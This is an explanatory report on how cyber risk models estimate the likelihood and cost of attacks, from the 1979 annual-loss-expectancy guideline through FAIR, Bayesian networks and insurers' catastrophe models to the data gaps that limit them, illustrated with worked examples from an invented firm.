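# Why imperfect cyber risk models are still used, and what that means for assessing AI risk

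## What is a cyber risk model, and what is it for?

A cyber risk model is an explicit account of how digital attacks and failures could harm an organisation, with estimates of how likely each harm is and how much it would cost. Companies, insurers and consultants have built such models since the 1970s. Some are a few lines in a spreadsheet and others are large commercial products, but nearly all combine these two estimates. "Model" here means a simplified description of part of the world, not an AI model.

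Much of this work uses a definition of risk from engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) divides the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for one possible course of events form a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. A hospital's list might include ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) in the patient records, with a 5% chance this year and a cost of $2 million. It might also include a flood in the server room, with its own probability and cost.

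Kaplan and Garrick also used "frequency" to mean a count from repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" to mean how confident somebody is, given what they know. They linked the two with the example of a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. An analyst who gives an attack a 5% chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower. Defining probability this way lets the analyst put a number on an event that has never happened at the firm, though the number may be a poor one.

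### Annual loss expectancy

Cyber models mostly express likelihood as frequency, the average number of events a year, and consequence as severity, the cost of one event in money. An attack that comes once every five years has a frequency of 0.2. Multiplying frequency by cost for each kind of event, and adding up the results, gives the annual loss expectancy, or ALE:

ALE = (F₁ × I₁) + (F₂ × I₂) + … + (Fₙ × Iₙ)

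F is the yearly frequency of a harmful event, I is its cost (its "impact"), and n is the number of events on the list. The measure goes back to the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), and the bureau's successor, NIST, still teaches it.

NIST's current guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), uses a payroll system as an example. (ERM is enterprise risk management, the oversight of all of a company's risks together.) In the example, security leaders are polled and estimate a 50 to 70% chance of an attack. They estimate that a successful attack would cost $1.7 million to $2.4 million, most likely $2 million. The guide multiplies 60% by $2 million and enters an exposure of $1.2 million in the firm's list of risks.

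The $1.2 million figure is an average over many imaginary years, so it would be a poor forecast of the loss in any one of them. On the guide's figures, the firm loses either nothing or around $2 million in a year, never $1.2 million, and the average alone doesn't show this.

Annualized loss expectancy (ALE) discards so much information that two firms with the same ALE can face very different risks. Suppose one firm suffers 100 small frauds a year at $1,000 each, so its ALE is $100,000. Another faces a single danger, a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100 million, so its ALE is also $100,000 (0.001 × $100 million). The first firm will lose close to $100,000 every year and can budget for it. The second will lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, but a $100 million loss may well bankrupt it.

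A manager who saw only the two ALEs would treat the firms alike. The security researcher Soo Hoo called this the measure's main drawback in *How Much Is Enough?*. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" for the same reason, arguing that a single number is not enough to convey the idea of risk. How much the lost information matters depends on who is deciding. The Stanford risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average may be enough for someone who cares about average losses, but not for anyone who is risk-averse and so gives extra weight to the extremes.

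### From one number to a range of outcomes

The remedy is a loss distribution, which gives the range of possible yearly losses and the probability of each. Modelers usually produce one with Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for every uncertain input, compute the resulting loss, and repeat this thousands of times. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann devised the method in the 1940s to simulate nuclear chain reactions, according to Boise State University's *Monte Carlo Simulations*.

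A hypothetical firm is worried only about ransomware. Its analysts don't know exactly how likely a successful attack is, so they estimate a yearly chance between 5% and 15% and treat every value in that range as equally plausible. For simplicity, they assume at most one attack a year. They expect nine in ten attacks to cost between $200,000 and $5 million, and they model the cost with a lognormal distribution, which has many moderate values and a long tail of large ones. Half of all attacks then cost less than $1 million.

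These inputs are invented but plausible. Claims Journal (2020) reported an analysis by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, that put the yearly chance of a data breach at 2% for small and mid-sized companies and about 50% for the 250 largest US firms. Cyentia's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that the chance of an incident had risen sharply for small and mid-sized firms, and put the median loss at almost $3 million.

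A computer then simulates one year. It draws a chance of attack from the 5–15% range, say 8%, and uses it like a weighted coin to decide whether an attack happens. If there is an attack, the computer draws a cost from the curve and records it; otherwise the year's loss is zero. It repeats this for 100,000 simulated years. About 90,000 of them have no loss, and the other 10,000 or so have losses ranging from a few tens of thousands of dollars to a few tens of millions. The middle row of the table below gives the result, and the other rows give the results if the true chance is at either end of the range.

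| Yearly chance of an attack | Average yearly loss (ALE) | Median yearly loss | 1-in-100-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $81,000 | $0 | $2.3 million |
| 5% to 15% | $161,000 | $0 | $3.5 million |
| 15% | $242,000 | $0 | $4.3 million |

The average is useful for comparison with a steady yearly expense, such as the price of a security product, but it gives almost no information about any particular year.

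The median annual loss is the middle value when the years are ranked by loss. Here it is zero, because nine years in ten bring no attack. A manager can learn little from it except that a typical year is quiet. It is easy to confuse with the median cost of an attack, which is $1 million in this example.

The 1-in-100-year loss is the amount the firm has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. In the simulation it is $3.5 million, the 1,000th largest of the 100,000 yearly losses. The firm can use it to judge whether it could survive a bad year. The chance of at least one such loss over ten years is nearly 10%, so people are wrong to read it as a century away. They are also wrong to read it as the worst case, because losses in the years above $3.5 million average about $6.1 million. Those few years account for well over a third of the ALE.

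An analyst can also plot the chance of losing more than any given amount of money in a year. Practitioners call this a loss exceedance curve, and it is essentially the "risk curve" that Kaplan and Garrick drew for reactor accidents. Commercial tools produce it automatically. The security vendor Zscaler's own page, *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation*, describes one that runs 1,000 simulations. With so few, the estimate of the 1-in-100-year loss depends on about ten simulated years and will vary noticeably from one batch to the next. Running more simulations fixes this but doesn't improve the original guesses about chance and cost, because a simulation only works out what those guesses imply.

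### What people use the numbers for

The oldest use of cyber risk models is choosing protections. Suppose a better backup system would cost the invented firm $50,000 a year and halve the chance of a successful attack. The ALE would fall by about $81,000, so on average the system would save more than it costs. At $120,000 a year, it would be worth buying only if the firm also put a value on avoiding the rare large loss.

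A firm buys insurance to protect itself from that rare large loss, because it could not absorb a loss of several million dollars. It should expect to pay more in premiums than it gets back in claims, since the insurer also has to cover its own costs. The ALE gives a rough idea of a fair premium. To decide how much cover to buy, the firm needs the upper part of the distribution. With cover up to $3.5 million, for example, it would still be exposed to a larger loss in one year out of 100.

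Boards of directors have to decide how much risk the company will accept and weigh cyber risk against other risks. An estimate such as a 1% yearly chance of losing more than $3.5 million helps because the board can compare it with estimates for a factory fire or a currency loss, which it can't usefully do with a rating of "high".

A company without a model still makes these decisions. Soo Hoo observed that a company always chooses some policy, even if the policy is to do nothing, and that any choice contains hidden judgements about likelihoods and costs. In his view, the purpose of a risk model is to make those judgements explicit so that colleagues can dispute them.

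The most common alternative to a risk model is the unaided judgement of an experienced person. Paté-Cornell accepts this where the right action is obvious or there is no time for anything else, as for a surgeon or pilot in an emergency. She objects that such judgements mix facts with the speaker's fears and wishes, give no sound basis for comparing risks, and tend to ignore how one failure makes another more likely. Another alternative is a checklist, which shows whether a firm has a given safeguard in place. It leaves out how likely an event is and how much damage it could do, so it cannot show which missing safeguard matters most.

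A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of impact along the other. An event with "high" likelihood and "high" impact goes in the red corner. The British government's National Risk Register uses one to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. *Cyber threat*, a review of assessment methods, says matrices are popular in cyber security because standards promote them and they seem easy to use. Researchers have found serious faults in them, but using a matrix at least makes people write down separate judgements of likelihood and impact.

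### How a model can be wrong

Calibration and validation are two checks that apply to any set of estimates. Estimates are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if an analyst gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. People can practise calibration, and NIST recommends training in which estimators ask themselves whether they would bet money on the true value falling inside their range, which tends to expose overconfidence. Validation means comparing a model's estimates with outcomes that were not used to build it.

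It is hard for a single firm to validate its model. Suppose the invented company goes ten years without a successful attack. The probability of that is about 60% if the true yearly chance of a successful attack is 5%, and about 20% if it is 15%. Ten years of records would therefore barely separate the two ends of the analysts' range, and would be even less useful for checking the estimate of a 1-in-100-year loss. If attacks on different firms are independent, one year of records from a thousand similar firms could separate them, with about 50 successful attacks at 5% and 150 at 15%. Yet according to NIST, even comparing old forecasts with what happened is rare in cyber security.

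When a model fails, it helps to know where. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates uncertainty about a model's parameters (its inputs may be wrong), its form (its structure may be wrong), and its completeness (it may leave out scenarios).

The most familiar problem is wrong inputs. If the invented firm's analysts had used the Cyentia Institute's median loss of almost $3 million instead of their own $1 million, and kept the same relative spread, every nonzero dollar figure in the table would roughly triple. Insurance records suggest lower losses for smaller companies. The analysts assumed that 5% of losses would reach $5 million, but in NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 0.7% of claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion did, compared with 24% at larger firms. More and better data can reduce this error, and analysts can carry the remaining uncertainty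 through the calculation as a range.

Even with perfect data, a model can be wrong because of its structure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between the world and a simplified model of it "approximation error". NIST's payroll example has an error of this kind. It multiplies the chance of an attack by the cost of a successful attack, without accounting for the chance that the attack fails. The same guide does account for this in a health system example, where it puts the chance of success at 30%. Applying that figure to the payroll system would cut the exposure from $1.2 million to $360,000.

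The choice of curve also matters, especially for the largest losses. Suppose the invented firm's analysts replace the lognormal with a Pareto distribution, in which probability falls more slowly as losses grow, and fit it to the same $1 million median and the same 5% chance of a cost above $5 million. The 1-in-100-year loss changes little, from $3.5 million to $3.1 million, but the 1-in-10,000-year loss rises from about $21 million to about $77 million. No firm has records that could show which curve is right for losses that rare. The NRC usually advises running the plausible alternatives and checking whether the decision changes.

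Missing scenarios are harder to deal with, because the output gives no sign of them. The invented firm modelled ransomware on its own machines, so a week-long failure at the company that hosts its software appears in none of the 100,000 imaginary years, however carefully the analysts chose their ranges. Critics of an early reactor study questioned why anyone should trust a list of scenarios, since any such list is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is always incomplete, but replied that an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to favour one option over another. They proposed adding an "other" category for the scenarios left off the list and asking what probability to assign it, given that nothing in it has happened yet.

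That turns a complaint into a question that can be answered with a number, though there is little evidence for any particular number. When the NRC knows that a model omits something, it instead accepts a deliberately pessimistic calculation as a way to show that the omission is too small to matter. For causes that nobody has recognised, it relies on safety margins, several independent layers of defence, and continued monitoring of the plant.

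## How have the models changed since 1979?

Modellers have spent more than four decades fixing faults in cyber risk models. They have replaced single averages with distributions, broken large guesses into smaller ones, and found ways to represent a single cause that harms many firms at once. They have had much less success finding good input data.

### The 1979 guideline

The idea behind annual loss expectancy is older than the guideline that made it official. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards and the ACM, a society for computing professionals, held a workshop on controlling access to computers. According to Boise State University's *Module 1*, one working group drew on the work of Robert Courtney, an IBM engineer. The group proposed estimating the probability and cost of six kinds of harm: destroying, disclosing or altering data, each either on purpose or by accident. Rein Turn and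 Norman Shapiro, two researchers at RAND, developed more formal equations for security risk but had too little data to make them useful.

Courtney's method got round the lack of data by asking for very little precision. The Bureau adapted it for federal agencies in its 1979 guideline, also known as FIPS PUB 65. A team picks the impact of each event from eight values, which run from $10 to $100 million in steps of ten. It picks the frequency from another eight, which run from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. It then looks up the ALE in a table or calculates it:

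ALE = 10^(f + i − 3) / 3

Here i is the impact's position on a scale where $10 is 1, $100 is 2, and so on, and f is the frequency's position on a scale where once in 300 years is 1, once in 30 years is 2, and so on. The formula still multiplies frequency by cost. An event that costs $100,000 (i = 5) and happens once in three years (f = 3) has an ALE of 10^5 / 3, or about $33,000, which the table rounds to $30,000.

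The National Bureau of Standards considered estimates within a factor of ten accurate enough in most cases. It saw no significant difference between damage of $110,000 and $145,000, or between 12 events a year and 30. Accepting rough estimates saves a team a lot of argument, but rounding to the nearest power of ten can move each figure by a factor of about three, and these errors multiply. Even if the team's judgement was perfect, an entry of $30,000 in the table could represent anything from about $3,000 to about $300,000.

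One of the guideline's examples estimates how often a fraud that has never happened would occur. An agency's payment system has good checks on the number and total value of its cheques, but between 100 and 1,000 people know that it is easy to change a recipient's address without detection. Any of them could divert cheques and cash them. The Bureau reasoned that this would happen much more often than once in 30 years, and probably much less often than once in ten days, which leaves two values on the scale. If one or two hundred people know of the weakness, the team should choose once in three years. If nearly a thousand know, or if managers tolerate some dishonesty, it should choose once in 100 days.

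The Bureau gave no cost for this fraud. If each instance costs $10,000, the ALE is about $3,000 at the lower frequency and $30,000 at the higher. A control that stopped the fraud for $10,000 a year would be worth buying only at the higher frequency, and the choice of frequency depends on a guess about how many people know how to commit the fraud.

The Bureau expected teams to refine important figures later, when choosing safeguards. In its example, safeguard A costs $10,000 a year and cuts the ALE by $34,000, a net saving of $24,000. Safeguard B costs $17,000 and cuts the ALE by $42,000, a net saving of $25,000. Buying both saves a net $31,000 rather than $49,000, presumably because they prevent some of the same losses. The overlap is useful to know, but estimates that are accurate only to within a factor of ten can't show that B is better than A by $1,000.

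The Bureau wrote that risk analysis was "still in the evolutionary phase", so it chose not to require every agency to use the same method.

### Why the first generation stalled

In the 1980s, developers turned risk analysis into software for personal computers. Soo Hoo names three commercial packages that still used ALE-based methods in the early 2000s: CRAMM, the Buddy System and the Bayesian Decision Support System. Software removed some of the drudgery. The Bureau had called the work "a tedious business" and suggested that teams do it for only half of each day. But with some packages, staff saw only a questionnaire and then a result. Many developers supplied little or no description of the model inside, so buyers had trouble comparing packages.

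The Bureau was renamed NIST in 1988 and brought the developers together that year at the first Computer Security Risk Management Model Builders Workshop. NIST and the National Security Agency wanted a common framework that would define the elements of a risk analysis and how they fit together. The workshop led to a revised draft and then to a second workshop. A shared framework could help buyers understand what they were comparing, but it couldn't show how often frauds or break-ins happened.

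Software with better mathematics was already on sale by 1991. NIST (1991) listed the packages that its risk management laboratory had examined, including @RISK, a spreadsheet add-in that ran Monte Carlo simulations and had 30 probability distribution functions. An analyst with reasonable inputs could therefore produce a full loss distribution on an office computer.

Five years later, the Office of Management and Budget's *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) removed the rule that US federal agencies prepare formal risk analyses. The office said agencies had spent substantial resources on complex analyses "with limited tangible benefit" to security. Some commenters on the draft objected that without a formal analysis they would struggle to convince senior managers that security was needed. Others agreed that the analyses were not worth their cost. Agencies still had to consider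 threats, weaknesses and the value of each system, but they no longer had to measure the risk precisely. The office's view of the analyses is a judgement, not a measurement, but it deserves some weight because the office itself had ordered them in 1978.

Part of the trouble was that computing had changed. The Office of Management and Budget noted that the 1978 rules suited central computer facilities running custom-built software, but that by 1996 almost every federal employee had access to systems connected to others outside. Teams following the 1979 guideline were supposed to work through an agency's applications and data files, on the grounds that there was a finite number of them. This was already slow when the files were on tapes in one building.

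Soo Hoo also blames the modellers' "binary view of security", in which a system is either secure or it isn't, for trapping them in endless assessment and disagreement. In her history *Measuring Risk* (2015), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University finds that regulators liked risk figures because they seemed objective, while practitioners disputed them. She argues that risk assessments were most valuable for what organisations learned while doing them, but that many were tempted to complete the assessments without learning anything. This would have been easy with a questionnaire that didn't show them the model behind it.

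Companies moved to non-numerical methods, which were easier to introduce and easier to get colleagues to accept. In 2000 Soo Hoo predicted that this move would be temporary.

### Starting from the decision

Soo Hoo proposed starting with the decision instead of an inventory. He borrowed decision analysis, which business researchers had developed in the 1960s. It breaks a problem into the available choices, the uncertainties that make choosing hard, and the decision-maker's preferences. The analyst draws an influence diagram, a chart of which quantities affect which others. The first version is simple, with a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. The analyst then uses the first results to judge which parts are worth modeling in more detail.

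The invented firm's backup system, which would halve the chance of a successful attack, shows why this helps. A successful attack costs the firm about $1.6 million on average, so a $50,000-a-year system pays for itself if the true yearly chance of a successful attack is above about 6%. Most of the analysts' range of 5% to 15% is above that, so they would gain little from estimating the chance more precisely. If the system cost $80,000 a year, the break-even point would be about 10%, the middle of the range, and further research could easily change the decision.

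Soo Hoo tried the approach in a case study, using public data on computer crime. He wrote that the model showed "quite convincingly" that the reported risks justified only the cheapest additional safeguards, so companies and government agencies reluctant to spend on security might have been right. But he called this conclusion "very weak", because the data were anecdotal and, in the view of many security experts, understated the extent and cost of computer crime.

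The distributions in such a model can show how unsure the analyst is about reported losses, but they don't correct for unreported losses unless the analyst makes a separate guess about them. Soo Hoo's model therefore resolved the gridlock, at least in theory, but still depended on the same poor records.

He expected insurance and the courts to improve them. Insurers would compile tables of losses as customers made claims. US judges already used a negligence test from a 1947 case, in which a defendant is at fault for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its severity. Each line of an ALE calculation multiplies the same two figures, so a company that feared lawsuits had a reason to collect them.

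### FAIR's factor tree

In 2006 Jack Jones published Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. He defined risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss", which is close to the 1979 definition. Unlike the 1979 model, FAIR breaks frequency and magnitude into smaller factors, each with a fixed definition, and sets out how they combine.

How often losses occur depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come into contact with the firm and how often that contact leads to an attempt. FAIR splits the cost of a successful attack into primary losses, such as lost work and repairs, and secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react. The table applies the tree to ransomware at the invented firm, using made-up values.

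| Factor | How it is obtained | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Estimate | 40 a year |
| Probability of action | Estimate | 5% |
| Threat event frequency | 40 × 5% | 2 attempts a year |
| Susceptibility | Estimate | 5% |
| Loss event frequency | 2 × 5% | 0.1 a year |
| Primary loss | Estimate | $1,200,000 |
| Secondary loss | 30% chance of $1,400,000 | $420,000 |
| Loss magnitude | $1,200,000 + $420,000 | $1,620,000 |
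| Average yearly loss | 0.1 × $1,620,000 | $162,000 |

Analysts can split susceptibility once more, into the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences, and compare the two. If the defences would stop all but the most capable 5% of the attackers who try, susceptibility is 5%. In practice, analysts enter a range for each factor and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a distribution of losses as well as the average in the last row.

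The tree makes disagreements easier to locate, because someone who thinks $162,000 is far too high has to say which factor is wrong. It also shows which factor a safeguard reduces. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails lowers susceptibility, for example, and good backups lower the primary loss.

FAIR does not tell the analyst what numbers to enter, and errors in the factors multiply. If an analyst estimates contact frequency, probability of action and susceptibility at twice their true values, the loss event frequency will be eight times too high. Peters and Eian (2026) point out in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* that FAIR has no complete procedure for collecting a firm's own data or for choosing and checking the distributions. They single out contact frequency and susceptibility as hard to estimate.

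Banks adopted FAIR anyway. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net from before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, describes it as the approach banks used most. In the same article, Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, calls modelling the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

### Letting the factors depend on each other

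The simplest way to simulate a FAIR tree is to draw each factor separately, so a high value for one doesn't affect the others. In real attacks the factors are related, because a skilled gang is more likely than an amateur both to get in and to do expensive damage.

Suppose that a skilled gang makes one in five of the attempts on the invented firm. Its attempts succeed 17% of the time and cost the firm $4.1 million when they do. The other attempts succeed 2% of the time and cost $1 million when they do. Averaged over all attempts, the chance of success is 5% and the cost of a successful attempt is $1.62 million, as in the table. With two attempts a year, an analyst who multiplies those averages gets $162,000 again. But most of the successful attacks come from the skilled gang, whose successes cost more, so the true average yearly loss is about $311,000.

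A Bayesian network handles this by recording which factors influence which. Each factor is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the example, arrows run from "attacker's skill" to both "success" and "cost". The firm can also use the network to infer causes from their effects. The next attempt has a 20% chance of coming from a skilled gang. If it succeeds, that chance rises to 68%, and the firm can revise its estimate of the damage before it has finished measuring it.

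Wang, Neil and Fenton rebuilt FAIR as a Bayesian network in 2020. According to *A system to calculate Cyber Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022), the Bayesian version allows a wider choice of loss distributions. It also has an extension that uses game theory to model how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

A network needs more numbers than a tree, though. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, where FAIR might need one. Peters and Eian add that the inputs still describe whole scenarios, and that firms may have no operational data to estimate or check them with.

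Erola and colleagues object that such approaches still leave out much of how a firm's assets, its safeguards and the threats it faces depend on each other. In their own system, each threat has a probability, each safeguard has a chance of failing, and each harm can trigger others. Stolen customer records might lead to a fine, and news of the fine might drive customers away. A Monte Carlo simulation follows these chains and adds up the cost of every harm that occurs. The analyst has to supply all the probabilities and costs.

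### One event, many victims

Insurers can't use a model of a single firm to assess accumulation risk, which arises because one failure at a shared supplier can produce claims from hundreds of customers in the same week. They already had models of hurricanes and earthquakes, which also damage many insured buildings at once, so they turned to the firms that build those models. By the time of the Risk.net article, underwriters (the people who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price) were commonly using those firms' services for cyber cover.

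A cyber catastrophe model works roughly as follows. The figures describe an invented insurer.

1. The modeller lists every policy, with the customer's size, industry and main technology suppliers, and the terms of the cover. The insurer has 1,000 customers. Each bears the first $100,000 of any loss, and the insurer pays the rest, up to $2 million.
2. The modeller writes a catalogue of thousands of possible events and gives each a yearly probability. One of them is a three-day failure at a large cloud provider, with a probability of 1%.
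3. For each event, the model identifies the customers affected. Here it is the 300 who run their systems on that provider. For software that spreads by itself, each customer would instead have a chance of infection that depends on its own systems and connections.
4. The model estimates each affected customer's loss, for example from its daily revenue and the length of the failure. In this case, each loses $400,000.
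5. The model applies the policy terms. The insurer pays $300,000 to each of the 300 customers, or $90 million in all.
6. A Monte Carlo simulation draws which events in the catalogue happen in each imaginary year and adds up what the insurer pays, which gives a loss distribution for the whole portfolio.

The cloud failure adds $900,000 to the insurer's average yearly payments (1% of $90 million). The average would be the same if each of the 300 customers instead had a separate, unrelated 1% chance of a failure that led to a $300,000 claim. But the unrelated failures would cost the insurer more than $3 million in fewer than one year in 3,000, whereas the cloud failure costs $90 million in one year in 100. A $10 million reserve would almost certainly cover the unrelated failures, but the cloud failure would ruin the insurer. Adding up separate ALEs wouldn't show this difference, because the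 total is $900,000 in both cases.

The weakest part of a cyber model is its catalogue of possible events. Hurricane modellers can draw on more than a century of storm records, but cyber modellers have only a few large events, such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware, which hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and the 2020 attack that spread through SolarWinds software. They therefore rely largely on expert judgement to estimate the probability of a worse event. *Cyber Risk Modeling Methods and Data Sets* (Dubois, Keskin and Tatar, 2022), a review for the Society of Actuaries of more than 200 studies and reports, lists inadequate data and interdependent risks among the main obstacles for insurers.

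Insurers' data on each customer also lacks detail. Erola and colleagues examined the standard forms that two modelling firms, RMS and AIR, had insurers use to record their policies. Neither form showed how a customer's systems were connected or which safeguards protected which systems.

The models seem to have brought insurers' prices closer together. Dubois and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2015 prices for the same amount of cover differed by up to 600% between insurers. In a 2020 survey of brokers and insurers, 61% reported that pricing had become more consistent, and the survey attributed the change to risk modelling and greater experience. Greater consistency is weak evidence that the prices are right, since insurers using similar models will tend to agree even when the models are wrong.

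### Models fed by live security data

All these models depend on estimates that people make occasionally, while a company's security software records activity on its computers every hour. Several groups of researchers have tried to predict incidents from such data. Peters and Eian describe two lines of earlier work. In the first, researchers predicted incidents for a whole organisation, mostly from public data and what an outsider can observe about its systems. Those models did little to identify which machines were causing the risk. In the second, researchers predicted malware infections on individual machines but did not combine the results into an estimate for the organisation.

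Peters and Eian work at Mnemonic, a Norwegian company that monitors other firms' computers for attacks. Their framework, published in September 2026, combines the two lines of work by estimating FAIR's loss event frequency directly from security records, without asking anyone to estimate contact frequency or susceptibility.

The researchers first had to define a loss event as something that appears in the data. In their trial, this meant a machine being named in a security incident. The trial covered about 111,000 machines at 23 organisations over 12 weeks, all running the same Microsoft security product. A program condensed the raw records into hourly and then weekly profiles of each machine. The profiles covered the machine's exposure, known weaknesses, protections and any signs of threats. The researchers also recorded whether each machine was in an incident that week.

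They then trained a statistical model to predict from a machine's profile in one week whether it would be in an incident the next week. They used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every week they retrained the model on all the data so far and used it to predict incidents in the week ahead. The output for each machine has to be a calibrated probability, so if a model produces only a ranking or a score, a further step converts it into a probability.

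The last stage combines the machines into services, business processes or the whole organisation. Peters and Eian give the example of a process that needs four working machines and has two spares, so it fails if more than two of the six are out of action. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance each week of an incident that puts it out of action for that week. If the incidents are independent, the process will fail about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that half of each machine's risk comes from a single flaw that would take down all six together. Each machine's chance of an incident is still about 1% a week, but the process will fail about once in four years.

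The framework therefore needs an estimate of how incidents on different machines are related, as well as accurate forecasts for each machine. Peters and Eian suggest using copulas, mathematical functions that combine separate probability distributions into one joint distribution, and then running a Monte Carlo simulation on the result. They left modelling these changing dependencies for future work. The framework also leaves out unmonitored machines and estimates only how often incidents happen, so a firm that adopts it still has to estimate what an incident would cost.

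## Where do the models go wrong?

Every model described so far, from the 1979 look-up table to weekly forecasts for individual machines, depends on records of past incidents, which are patchy. Complete records would help but would not be enough, because a few enormous losses can outweigh all the others, one cause can harm thousands of firms together, and attackers change their methods when defenders do.

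### Incidents that nobody counts

An incident enters a database only if somebody detects, reports and records it. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) explains why so many incidents are missing. Thieves who copy data leave the original in place, so the victim may notice nothing, and an IBM survey found that breaches took more than 200 days to detect on average. Companies also have little reason to report breaches, since the news may put off customers and investors.

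Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year. Firms detect half of them and report 40% of those, and the people who compile a database find half of the reports. The database then contains 100 incidents. If a new law raises the reporting rate to 80% and nothing else changes, the database will contain 200 incidents the next year, and cyber incidents will seem to have doubled. The number of recorded breaches in the US grew substantially after states began to pass notification laws, so part of that growth probably came from the laws.

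Many researchers use a US database that almost certainly misses most small data breaches. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reports that the database, run by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, had 8,754 breaches of known size from more than 14 years. It also reports that European authorities received 64,684 applications related to data breaches in the first nine months of the EU's data protection law. The two counts cover different places under different rules, but those differences are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

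Some breaches are reported long after they happen, so a breach database will show too few for the most recent year or two. An analyst who draws a trend line through those years may find an improvement that never happened. Among 214 breaches that one database added in the second half of 2012, half had happened within the previous 49 days, but a tenth were more than 570 days old. Uber's breach of October 2016, which exposed data on 57 million people, became public only in November 2017.

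Records of what incidents cost are even scarcer. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) starts with 132,126 incidents from Advisen, which sells data on cyber losses. Only 3,792, under 3%, included the financial loss and the victim's revenue and number of employees. Some of the loss figures come from lawsuits and fines, so these incidents are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

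The invented firm from earlier, which worries about ransomware, would find 110 cases of extortion in that data, with a median loss of about $10,000. Its analysts had assumed $1 million, and the Cyentia Institute's median for incidents of all kinds was almost $3 million. An analyst could cite either published median, and switching between them would change the firm's annual loss expectancy by a factor of about 300 if the relative spread of costs stayed the same.

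The models go wrong partly because the people who compile databases of cyber incidents don't agree on what they are counting. *A taxonomy of cyber risk taxonomies*, by Rabitti, Khorrami Chokami and colleagues, compares some of the many schemes in use. The FBI sorts complaints into 31 categories, including romance fraud, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has eight, all of them kinds of data breach. Insurers often prefer a few broad categories because each then contains more events to analyse. Anyone who merges databases has to decide which categories match, and those decisions affect the resulting frequencies.

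Incident records include hardly any failed attacks, so most of the evidence is lost. Wheatley and colleagues note that almost-successful attacks seem to be reported less often than data left exposed by accident. The invented firm in the earlier FAIR example faces two attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, so over ten years it should expect about 20 attempts and one success. A record of that one success can't show whether the firm has good defences and was attacked often (20 attempts with a 5% chance each) or has poor defences and was rarely attacked (two attempts with a 50% chance each).

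Wheatley and colleagues argue that reporting will be broad and consistent only if the law requires it. They want it to include near misses, graded on a simple severity scale like the one for nuclear incidents. Guo and colleagues supplemented existing records with more than 500 facts about each organisation, such as its size, opening hours and customer reviews. They found that this improved estimates of which kinds of incident an organisation would suffer, but that it was still hard to estimate how often. Extra detail about known victims also does not reveal incidents that nobody reported.

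### One answer worth $10 billion

Researchers who lack records of losses can survey people instead, but a single answer can distort the estimate, as *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains. A researcher who surveys 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million has to multiply every reported dollar by 200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

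In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses from identity theft and roughly tripled the estimate. The researchers threw both out because one didn't describe identity theft and the other didn't fit the record. The FTC's estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. These swings are more likely to be noise than real changes in crime.

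Larger surveys reduce this problem more slowly than one might expect. Exaggerations and understatements don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't be below zero but has no upper limit. Victims are also rare. If 2% of 1,000 people have lost money, the estimate depends on 20 answers, and if losses are as concentrated as US wealth, about half the total will come from one of those 20. Surveying more people also doesn't reduce the share of invented losses. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% invent a loss, up to half of the reported victims are fictitious.

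Florêncio and Herley concluded that the cybercrime surveys of the time could not be trusted at all. Most of their examples concern individuals, and all are now old, but their main test, comparing the average with the median, applies to any survey of losses. For US household wealth, the average is about 4 times the median, and the Federal Reserve handles this concentration by adding a special sample of very rich households to its general one. At higher ratios, the necessary samples soon become impractically large. They estimated that a survey would need over a million people to measure phishing losses as well as an existing one measured card fraud. They advise readers to discard any survey that gives an average without a median or some other measure of concentration.

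Insurance claims are better evidence in one respect, because insurers have to pay them and so have a reason to check them. But they leave out losses at uninsured firms, and policies often cover only part of a loss.

### When a few losses outweigh the rest

The ratio of average to median is just as troubling for real losses. Malavasi and colleagues had cost data for 719 malicious data breaches. The median cost was $530,000 and the average was $24.9 million, 47 times as much. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much or most of the total.

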